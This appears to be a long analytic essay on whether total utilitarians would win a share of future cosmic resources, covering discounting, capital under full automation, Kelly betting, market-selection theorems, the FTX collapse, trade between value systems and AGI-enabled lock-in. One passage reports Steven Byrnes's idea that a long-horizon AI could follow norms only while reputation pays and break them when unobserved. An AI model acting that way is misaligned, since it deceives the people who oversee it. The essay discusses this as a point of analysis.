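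Sexual reproduction may explain why humans have short horizons. Hanson notes in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* that a child carries only half of each parent's genes, so selection should lead parents to discount by roughly a factor of two per generation. With 30-year generations, that is about 2.3 per cent a year, which he considers close to actual financial returns. An AI system that makes exact copies of itself would not have this reason to discount.

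Hanson also blames poor incentives. A failed five-year plan can ruin a career, but someone who writes a fifty-year plan will probably have retired before anyone can judge it. He suggests prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, to make long-range forecasters more accountable. If humans remain too short-sighted, he would consider freeing some organisations from tight human control and selecting them for their ability to grow their assets. He admits he is hesitant about creating powerful entities with preferences unlike ours. Total utilitarians should be hesitant too, because an organisation selected only for growing its assets is very close to an agent that values only growth.

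### Capital after full automation

When the rich save more today, the extra machines per worker raise wages and lower the return on capital, which tends to limit the resulting inequality. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would remove this limit. Once robots could do all the work, extra capital would be useful without extra workers, and the share of income going to capital owners would rise from the historical 20 to 40 per cent in rich countries towards 100 per cent. Almost everything would eventually belong to people who were rich at the time of the transition, or to their heirs, and among these to whoever saved most and invested best for long-run growth.

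A family that spent its capital could also essentially never rebuild its fortune. Today the founders and early employees of a new firm can become richer than families with inherited wealth, but in an automated economy the entrepreneurs would be machines, and the profits would go to their owners. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more people to set up trusts that leave wealth to their descendants but limit how quickly they can spend it.

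Charitable foundations could do well in such a world. American ones generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, but if capital earned 30 per cent, a foundation that spent the minimum would still grow by more than 23 per cent a year. A utilitarian foundation could pursue its aim for centuries without relying on anyone's heirs to share it. Its main handicap would be starting small, because large investors can get better investments. Private firms, which most small investors cannot buy into, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. A small foundation that earned 5 per cent and spent nothing would grow no faster than the fortune of a billionaire who earned 8 per cent and spent 3 per cent.

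Albrecht doubts that capital will accumulate in this way without limit (*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). Capital income can dwarf wages through accumulation alone only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus whatever savers require for waiting. In Becker's model, the return eventually falls too low for this. But total utilitarians require very little for waiting, so they would be among the last to stop accumulating.

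A more basic objection is that the forecast assumes property rights will hold at any scale, up to whole galaxies. Governments have often seized or cancelled large fortunes in much less turbulent times. Voters who still control the state will have strong reasons to redistribute wealth once their own labour earns nothing, and if they lose control, whoever replaces them may have no interest in honouring a foundation's property deeds. One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects the human share of capital to fall to about zero, because AI systems will know much more than humans about which new forms of capital are valuable. If the law lets such systems own property, those instructed to accumulate wealth would save more than almost any human.

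Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid it by moving their factories to a tax haven, international waters or outer space. They note that if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest and the median income, the future might belong to the groups with the most children. This would suit total utilitarians, who already want more happy people, provided their children kept their values.

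### How linear value can lead to ruin

Linear value implies indifference to risk, because a certain gain of ten galaxies is worth as much as a 50% chance of twenty. As discussed earlier, this indifference helps total utilitarians copy bold rivals, but it can ruin them over many rounds.

Suppose an investor can repeatedly bet any part of her wealth at even money, and wins 60 per cent of the time. If she stakes everything each time, she either doubles her wealth or loses it all, and each bet multiplies her expected wealth by 1.2. After 20 bets her expected wealth is 38 times what she started with. But she has only a 0.004 per cent chance of winning all 20, and otherwise she has nothing. The expected value comes entirely from the case where she wins every bet and becomes about a million times richer.

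If she stakes a fraction f each time, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Over many bets, her wealth will typically grow at a rate of

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Investors call this the Kelly stake. The table compares it with other stakes over 20 bets, taking 12 wins and 8 losses as the typical result.

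| Stake | Growth per bet | Typical final wealth | Expected final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 2.0% | 1.50 | 2.19 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.95 | 4.66 |
| 100% | Ruin | 0 | 38.3 |

When a bet is favourable, expected wealth always rises with the stake, so an investor whose utility is linear in money bets everything every time. Typical wealth rises only up to the Kelly stake, and an investor who repeatedly bets twice that much typically loses money slowly.

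Trammell and Patel report a general version of this result. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, and some people roughly follow the Kelly rule, then given enough time those people will almost certainly own a share of the world's wealth arbitrarily close to all of it. They need not value wealth logarithmically. A total utilitarian could also follow the Kelly rule, but each time she would be turning down a bet with a higher expected payoff.

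### What the market-selection theorems prove

Economists have also studied whether investors who make good forecasts drive out those who make bad ones in financial markets. *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) cites an earlier result by Lawrence Blume and David Easley that if everyone uses the same saving rule, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their returns end up with all the wealth. This agrees with the Kelly rule.

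The results are different when investors can choose how much to save. Sandroni showed that among equally patient investors, those who predict most accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that in complete markets, where for every possible circumstance investors can buy a contract that pays out if it occurs, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitude to risk.

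One reason is that complete markets leave no bargains. Other investors would bid for the 60 per cent bet until a contract that pays $1 for a win cost 60 cents. At that price the bet has no average gain, so the Kelly stake is zero, and anyone who knows the true odds and is even slightly averse to risk would decline it. Where risky bets still earn a higher average return, a cautious investor earns less but adjusts how much she saves, which offsets the difference in returns in the long run.

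Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index,

s = ln β − I.

Here β is the weight an investor gives to the next period relative to this one, and I measures how far her beliefs are from the truth. This measure is the average, over what actually happens, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability she assigned. An investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

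Suppose investors bet on a fair coin. An investor with a β of 0.98 who knows that the coin is fair has an index of −0.020. A more patient one with a β of 0.99 who thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance has an index of −0.030, so she will lose her wealth in the long run. If she thought the chance was 55 per cent, her index would be −0.015, and she would end up with all the wealth. Patience can thus make up for moderate mistakes. A total utilitarian's index is no higher because she wants more than other people do.

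These theorems assume that an extra unit is always worth less than the one before, and that its value rises without limit as an investor approaches having nothing, so she never risks everything. Exactly linear values violate both assumptions. At fair prices, an investor with linear values has no reason to avoid staking all her wealth on a coin toss, and if she does so often enough, she will be ruined. An investor who values c units at c^0.99 has almost linear values but meets both assumptions, so the theorems apply to her.

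They also assume that total resources have an upper limit, and may not hold if the economy grows too quickly. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) found that survival in a growing economy depends on risk aversion as well as on patience and accuracy. This fits the earlier comparison of savers, because in the standard model the same parameter, γ, measures both dislike of risk and reluctance to postpone spending. In Yan's model, even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with badly wrong beliefs dominate the market. If preferences are identical, investors with wrong beliefs disappear, but his calibrations suggest that this happens extremely slowly.

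Other results further limit when the theorems apply. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) show in *Market Selection* that accurate investors beat inaccurate ones with the same preferences if either total resources or relative risk aversion has an upper limit. All three formulas in the first section meet the limit on risk aversion, but the result doesn't show which of them would win. In Borovicka's model, which treats attitudes to risk and to delay as separate traits, accurate and inaccurate investors can coexist, or the less accurate can dominate.

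Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, the shape of an investor's utility function can affect whether the investor survives. Markets would be very incomplete in a race for space. Nobody can sell reliable insurance against extinction, a coup or the loss of every galaxy to a faster rival, because the insurer might not be there to pay. The theorems for complete markets therefore give total utilitarians little assurance of surviving the contests that matter most to them.

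Even ordinary firms can fail by maximising expected value. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), describes a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected discounted sum of their dividends eventually fail with probability one. Their owners do better on average by taking money out than by keeping a reserve big enough for every run of bad luck. Firms that follow other rules have some chance of surviving forever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that did not maximise profits.

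### A linear attitude to money in practice

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he meant to give most of his fortune away, defended a nearly linear attitude to money on Twitter in December 2020. His example was someone with $100,000 who has a 10 per cent chance of winning 10,000 times her stake. The Kelly rule would have her bet about $10,000, but Bankman-Fried wrote that he would bet closer to $50,000 because his own utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. He was discussing a single bet with extraordinary odds, whereas someone who repeatedly staked five times the Kelly amount on the 60 per cent bet would be staking everything each time.

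In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. He accepted, on the condition that the second world was separate from the first and as valuable, and did not rule out playing again. After 20 rounds, the expected number of worlds would be about 1.5, but the chance that any world was left would be about one in 700,000.

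FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and the exchange could not pay them. It had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of their deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later. His attitude to risk may have contributed to the collapse, but it cannot be the only cause. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen sharply, and the company kept poor records. Linear betting also doesn't require fraud, since an investor can take enormous risks with her own money. Still, the case shows that some people who want money for altruistic ends take the argument for linear betting seriously.

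### Spreading risks among people with the same values

A total utilitarian does not mind whether she or someone with the same values owns a galaxy. If a thousand utilitarians each stake everything on separate even-money bets with a 60 per cent chance of winning, about 600 of them will win, and the group's wealth will grow by about 20 per cent. If they share their winnings equally after each round, they will almost certainly have between 25 and 55 times their original wealth after 20 rounds. A thousand Kelly investors who shared in the same way would have only about twice theirs.

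A group of this size needs to share its winnings after every round. If each person kept her winnings and bet them again, there would be only a 4 per cent chance that anyone had money left after 20 rounds. A group of a million could manage without sharing, since about 37 people would win every bet and together own roughly 38 times what the whole group had at the start.

Neither method works if everyone wins or loses together. A stock market crash, a war or a disaster caused by AI would hit most utilitarians at once, and they may all favour the same investments because they read the same arguments. Bankman-Fried had become one of the largest donors to effective altruism, so his losses took away a large part of the movement's resources.

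*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) describes a market in which a varied group wins even though nearly all its members lose. An urn starts with one red and one white ball. Each period, a ball is drawn and put back with another of the same colour. Skilled traders know what is in the urn before each draw. Unskilled traders each believe in a fixed probability of red, and together their beliefs cover every possible value. If all the traders are less averse to risk than a logarithmic investor, the unskilled group eventually holds all the wealth. Its members save more because they expect high returns on their own predictions, and the wealth ends up with those whose belief happens to match how often red comes up. A movement whose members make many different bets could gain in a similar way, provided the lucky ones keep its values after they become rich.

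Even a lone utilitarian should not always bet everything, because she wants galaxies, not money. Suppose people will one day divide the galaxies in proportion to wealth, and her rivals' combined wealth stays at 1 unit. If she has R units, her share of the galaxies will be R/(1+R), which is the same as the satiable formula. Her utility is linear in galaxies, but competition for a fixed number of them makes her satiable in money.

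How much she should risk then depends on her wealth. If she starts with as much as all her rivals combined, staking everything on each of 20 bets in a row gives her an expected share of 0.004 per cent, while Kelly betting typically raises her share from 50 to 60 per cent. If she starts with a billionth of her rivals' combined wealth, her share is almost proportional to her money, so staking everything gives her an expected share of 38 billionths, compared with about 2 billionths under Kelly betting.

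Trammell and Patel give similar advice to anyone who wants a larger share of the future. People who are not yet among the richest should take unusual risks, although they will probably go bust. Those who become the richest should save almost everything and invest it to balance growth against the risk of ruin. If small groups of total utilitarians follow this advice, their expected share of the future will rise, but they will most likely lose everything.

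## What share human-like values would keep

Even a total utilitarian who saves patiently and avoids ruin will have to share the galaxies with everyone else who always wants more resources. Many of these rivals will not be utilitarians, and some may not be human.

### Who else has linear values

A total utilitarian would compete for every galaxy with people who want ever more blissful copies of themselves and with people who want ever more monuments to themselves. Losing a galaxy to the first group would be less bad by her values, because the copies' happiness counts in her total, even if she thinks the same galaxy could have held happier minds. A galaxy of monuments would be worth nothing to her, because it contains nobody.

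Other people may want to own galaxies without using them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to collecting stamps. Like a growth-only agent, a collector never has to stop gathering galaxies and turn them into something else. But she would be reluctant to burn them, since that would shrink her collection, and she may not mind who lives in them. A utilitarian could offer to guard the collection in exchange for permission to settle it, so both could get most of what they want from the same galaxies.

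Contests for status can also absorb any amount of resources. Forethought gives the example of people who want more galactic-scale art installations than a rival has. Suppose one contestant uses 600 galaxies for this and the other uses 400. If each gave up nine-tenths of their galaxies, they would have 60 and 40. The same contestant would lead by the same ratio, and 900 galaxies would be free for other uses. Either contestant would lose ground by doing this alone, so a utilitarian who wanted to buy the galaxies would have to get both to agree.

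Religious and political movements may be tougher competitors, because their members can be as patient and unselfish as any utilitarian. Someone who wants to fill the universe with worship could use every galaxy for that purpose, and better advice may not change her mind. Forethought observes that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken, and people may use very capable AI in the same way.

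AI systems could also have linear goals of their own, like the paperclip maximiser's. In a comment on *Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith 2024), an essay about how to treat agents with different values, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described two advantages such systems might have. An AI that cares only about the distant future can follow norms while a good reputation is useful and break them when it can get away with it, unlike a rival that sincerely respects them. It may also need allies less, since it can copy itself. Byrnes was not sure how decisive these advantages would be.

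### A guess at the altruists' share

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought make the rough guess that if 1 person in N is an altruist of the relevant kind when people bargain over the future, altruists will make up about 10 in N of those with approximately linear values of any sort.

Suppose a hundred people have equal resources, and ten of them have linear values. One of the ten is an altruist, and the other nine want copies of themselves, monuments, worship or something else without limit. The remaining ninety people have satiable values. If they keep what they need and trade away the rest, the ten will divide nearly everything, and the altruist's share will rise from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

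With N = 1,000, trade would raise the altruist's share from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. Whatever N is, the guess implies that about a tenth of people have linear values, if all the altruists do. Trade with satiable people can therefore multiply the altruists' share by about ten. No data directly support the estimate of a tenth. In Bain and Bongiorno's survey, between 8 and 39 per cent of people wanted as much money as they could get, but the survey's largest prize, $100 billion, is tiny on a cosmic scale.

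Forethought expects altruists to be over-represented because hardly anyone today has values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. But linear values could become much more common among everyone else. One reason is that as people get richer, they spend more on whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied, and that desire may have nothing to do with altruism.

The other reason is that people might change their values after reflection. Forethought suggests that, with enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulations of themselves thinking for millions of years from different starting points. Many might come to see their contentment with a small future as a mistake. The next table shows how such changes would affect the example with a hundred people.

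| Change | Altruists | Others with linear values | Altruists' share after trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Wealth gives 40 more people linear private aims | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Reflection turns 10 more people into altruists | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| Both | 11 | 49 | 18% |

Wealth helps altruists only if it makes people more altruistic. Billionaires give away a small part of their income and reinvest most of the rest, so Forethought thinks their giving may be between 20 and 50 per cent of what they spend. How they eventually use those investments will matter more than what they give now.

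Reflection may not change what people do, either. Forethought imagines someone who is buying her partner a birthday present and suspects that, after countless years of ethical thought, she could no longer justify favouring her partner over a stranger. Few people in her position would give the money to the stranger instead. Her wiser self could not easily persuade her in an afternoon, just as we could not easily explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

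People who do follow their reflections may end up further apart. In Forethought's simplest model, each person's views take a random walk from a common starting point, and the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. After a hundred times as much reflection, their views would be ten times as far apart on average. The model leaves out anything that might draw people towards the same answer, such as stronger arguments for one view than for its rivals.

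Total utilitarians have little historical reason to expect that everyone will adopt their view. Families in rich countries have shrunk over the past two centuries, although a total utilitarian might well have wanted a larger number of happy people. Forethought estimates that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

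MacAskill has revised his own estimates in light of these arguments. He once thought the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10 per cent, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent. He measures value by whichever moral view is correct, so these figures are not estimates of total utilitarians' share of the galaxies.

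### When utilitarians disagree with one another

Altruists who control a tenth of the galaxies may still disagree about what to do with them. If value adds up across separate regions of space, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the ideal future contains as many copies of it as possible. Forethought suggests that this arrangement might be as large as a planet or as small as a sugar-cube-sized computer. It also thinks the best arrangement is probably far better than almost all the others.

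Some of the evidence comes from people's descriptions of their best moments. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy love brought him, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with epilepsy might be worth ten years of his life. Forethought doubts that either would have made the trade. But in a survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the intensity of experience varies this much in human brains, it might vary far more in minds designed for pleasure.

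In a simple model, one flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose the future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is only 0.03, and just one future in a thousand scores above 0.48. With six factors, a future could score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. One flaw could also ruin a use of a galaxy. Two utilitarians might agree about everything except whether a certain kind of mind is conscious, and one would regard the other's galaxies as almost worthless.

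Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, asks what would stop classical utilitarians from splitting into factions, one making "hedonium-1" and another "hedonium-2", and becoming "paperclippers to each other". How much each faction would lose depends on how much it values what the others make. Suppose ten factions each use a tenth of the galaxies to make their own favourite experience, and value the other factions' favourites at a fraction q of their own. Each then gets 0.1 + 0.9q of the value it would get if all ten agreed with it.

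| Value of other factions' favourites (q) | Value each faction gets |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 91% |

If utilitarians own a tenth of all galaxies and q is 0.01, each faction achieves only about 1 per cent of what it could achieve with the whole affectable universe.

The case for a low q is that ideals which agree in ordinary life can lead to very different outcomes when people pursue them to extremes. Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral views to the train lines around San Francisco. Several lines share a track through the city, so it doesn't matter which train you take there, but they later divide and end up far apart. Similarly, classical and negative utilitarians agree that we should relieve pain today, but in the extreme, classical utilitarians want a universe of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one.

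Utilitarians who count both pleasure and pain can still disagree about how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. The philosopher Simon Knutsson quotes Shulman's proposal to distinguish traditional from negative-leaning utilitarians by how they would trade hedonium against "dolorium", its equivalent for pain. One utilitarian might accept a galaxy of dolorium in return for two of hedonium, while another would want a thousand. The two would disagree about many futures that contained any pain.

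But fat tails alone do not prove that q is low. They imply that a random use of resources would be poor, and another utilitarian's favourite experience is not random. Two people who both search for intense pleasure will probably reject most of the same bad options. Carlsmith says we would need to know much more about when this agreement breaks down, and he expects a great many people to do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would.

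If utilitarians differ only about which circuits produce a given feeling, research might also settle their disagreement before anyone has to build anything. Disagreement about which feeling is best may be harder to resolve. Derek Parfit observed that quenching a strong thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If he is right, the experiences themselves give us no way to rank them. Forethought considers the reply that the best experiences are the ones that most attract us, but people also value hard exercise and sad films, which can be unpleasant.

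Agreement would be easier if having a good experience made people recognise how good it was. Two utilitarians who had tried both kinds of hedonium might then rank them the same way. Forethought sees some merit in this view but warns against being confident in it. Even if the view is right, the best experiences might be open only to minds very unlike ours, in which case human utilitarians could not try them and compare.

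### Hedonium and human lives

Total utilitarians also have to choose between hedonium and the kind of life most people would recognise as good. Shulman's Eudaimonians want to fill the stars with people leading rich and varied lives. A reader asked who would win a race between them and classical utilitarians who wanted to turn everything into "utilitronium". The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* describes that word as either a synonym for hedonium or a broader term for whatever is ultimately valuable.

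On Shulman's account of the race, neither side should have much of an advantage. Instructions for human lives are probably longer than instructions for hedonium, but a longer file would slow a probe very little. Selection at the frontier therefore gives little reason to expect hedonium instead of people.

The difference appears once the competition is over. Another reader thought that hedonium would use resources more efficiently, and warned that a society of varied people might start to evolve again and end up with more misery than happiness. Private utopias could also contain suffering if their owners enjoyed violent games with conscious victims. Shulman replied that people like to create happiness when it takes few resources, and might buy hedonium to make up for any suffering they caused, as people now buy carbon offsets. A mostly human future would then include some hedonium without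 anyone having to become it.

In theory, a sufficiently powerful utilitarian would turn people as well as empty galaxies into hedonium. Carlsmith points out that human bodies are also made of atoms, and that hedonium would be a much more efficient use of them. A paperclip maximiser would kill everyone for the same reason. He thinks decent people differ from both because they give weight to what others want for its own sake, even when those others have different values and are too weak to resist.

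One of Carlsmith's readers objected that utilitarians can include this in their theory by counting the satisfaction of people's preferences, including the wish to be left alone. Carlsmith had already rejected preference utilitarianism as a complete theory, partly because it has trouble with possible people and sadists. Someone can also combine a linear view of value with a separate rule against taking what belongs to others. She would fill unclaimed galaxies with hedonium and leave Earth alone. She would give up almost none of the galaxies by following this rule, though it might slow her down against rivals who don't follow it.

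Whether a universe of hedonium would count as a victory for human values depends partly on what makes a value human. Human origin alone is a weak test. Hedonium would pass it if people had chosen it and machines had carried out their wishes, but paperclips could pass it too. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who want above all to make paperclips. If they took most of the galaxies, the resulting universe of paperclips would also have a human origin.

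A stricter test is whether most people would recognise the result as good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a future of one perfect experience repeated forever would be worthless because it leaves out our aversion to boredom, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it. Total utilitarians want happiness, as nearly everyone does, so their victory would be more human than the paperclip sect's, but the most efficient way to produce happiness might strike most people as alien.

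### Share and satisfaction

The paperclip sect also shows why getting only a small share need not be a disaster for everyone else. In Carlsmith's story, the sect's members are cleverer and more productive than other people, and they gradually become the most powerful group without breaking any laws. They use most of the universe for paperclips, but everyone else keeps a "backyard" that is secure and enormous by today's standards.

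Carlsmith would still regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from being murdered or robbed, because nobody owned the distant galaxies. He compares it to losing a race to settle an uninhabited country.

Someone with satiable values may hardly notice the loss. Suppose her satisfaction is R/(1+R), where R is the number of stars she controls, and she gets all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. That is only one of the 20 billion affectable galaxies, but her satisfaction is within a hundred-billionth of the maximum. A total utilitarian with the same stars would achieve one 20-billionth of what he wants.

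Security matters much more to a person with satiable values than to a total utilitarian. If the chance of keeping her galaxy falls from 100 to 99 per cent, her expected satisfaction falls by 0.01, a billion times as much as she loses by giving up every other galaxy. For a total utilitarian with a tenth of the affectable universe, the same fall in security would reduce the expected share from 10 to 9.9 per cent, and the total utilitarian would accept that in exchange for another hundredth of the universe.

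A small share won't satisfy people who also care about what happens outside it. Someone who cannot bear suffering anywhere will not be content with a happy Milky Way if other owners torture digital minds. Carlsmith calls objections to what others do with their own property "meddling preferences". He thinks liberal societies should usually ignore them, but makes an exception for cruelty, since no one may abuse a child or a digital mind in private.

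The next table roughly ranks four kinds of human value. Growth means how fast a value's share is likely to rise, including through trade, and satisfaction means how fully a small but secure share would fulfill it.

| Kind of value | Growth | Security | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative | High | Medium | Low |
| Linear private wants | Medium to high | Medium to high | Low |
| Status | Medium | Low | Depends on rivals |
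| Local and satiable | Low | Low without protection, high with it | High |

People with aggregative values rank high for growth because they have little reason to be impatient or to keep anything for themselves. They are less secure, though, because a rival can threaten to cause suffering. People who want copies of themselves may discount the future and grow more slowly, but they are harder to threaten this way because they care less about suffering elsewhere. Status seekers make enemies of whoever they want to overtake. People who only want things locally have the most to gain from law, since their homes are easy to find and they may not have kept up with their neighbours' weapons.

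It is uncertain whether law can protect small owners indefinitely. In his comment on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes wondered if secure boundaries are only temporary, because future weapons may favour attack and AI systems may be unable to prove to each other that they intend to keep a bargain. Shulman answered that two AI systems could openly build a third to enforce their agreement, then gradually hand over their resources to it. If this works, small owners could have reliable protection even among much larger ones, provided they join the agreement while the larger owners still need them.

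### Shares fixed before selection can act

Growth and trade can change shares only while ownership can still change. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any intellectual work, would make it possible to preserve a set of values and pursue it competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They call an outcome locked in once most of the earlier uncertainty about it is gone.

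Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant government could do this. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, and give it control of the police and army or make their robots obey it. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working versions learned and changed, the government would reload the original to check that they still had the same aims. This would be like asking the people who wrote the American constitution what they had meant, instead of leaving judges to interpret it.

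A government would not need all this technology at the start. It might first secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period. It would then have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years. If it halved the risk with each new period, that chance would be 81 per cent. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the point at which a regime can keep extending its hold in this way.

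Selection for patience would be much too slow to compete. In the earlier example of patient and impatient savers, a patient group that started with 1 per cent of all wealth took 250 years to reach just over half. If a government fixed everyone's share after 30 years, the group would have less than 2 per cent. Trade could work faster, because people can sell their claims to distant galaxies before anyone sets out for them.

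The number of people in power when the shares are fixed also matters. Suppose again that 1 per cent of the population are altruists, another 9 per cent have other linear values and the rest are satiable. A group of rulers drawn at random from this population divides the universe by trade, and leaves the distant galaxies unused if none of the rulers has linear values.

| Number of rulers | Chance of at least one altruist | Altruists' expected share |
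|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

A single ruler reduces the altruists' expected share by 90 per cent. A hundred rulers give them about the same expected share as the whole population would, but leave a 37 per cent chance that they get nothing. People do not become dictators at random, and Forethought expects those who seize power to be unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. They would also have no need to listen to anyone who disagreed with them.

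Even without a dictator, the first division of space could last forever if star systems are easy to defend. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach. So space might be divided soon after AI makes the technology possible. If star systems belong to whoever reaches them first, whoever is most powerful at that time will own nearly everything, while an auction would favour whoever is richest.

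Even after an equal division, the rules on resale would affect people's final shares. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, a ban on selling would keep her share at 1 per cent, whereas free trade would raise it to about 10 per cent. The ban would also protect people who might regret selling before they had thought about what they wanted.

Wei Dai has argued for keeping such choices open, especially the choice of whether to give AI systems with different values part of the universe. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he imagined our descendants studying moral philosophy for millions of years and finding the right answer, but realising that they now controlled only a small fraction of the universe. He wrote that we could always hand over resources later if we still thought it right.

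Carlsmith replied that a handful of programmers could use the same argument to take everything for themselves and decide later whether to share it with the rest of humanity. Wei Dai saw two differences. First, other people would not trust the programmers to share and might fight them, while the AI systems would be receiving power they did not already have. Second, the programmers should not trust themselves either, because individuals and small groups who try to settle morality alone tend to become overconfident or get stuck. He thought only humanity as a whole had shown it could make sustained progress in philosophy.
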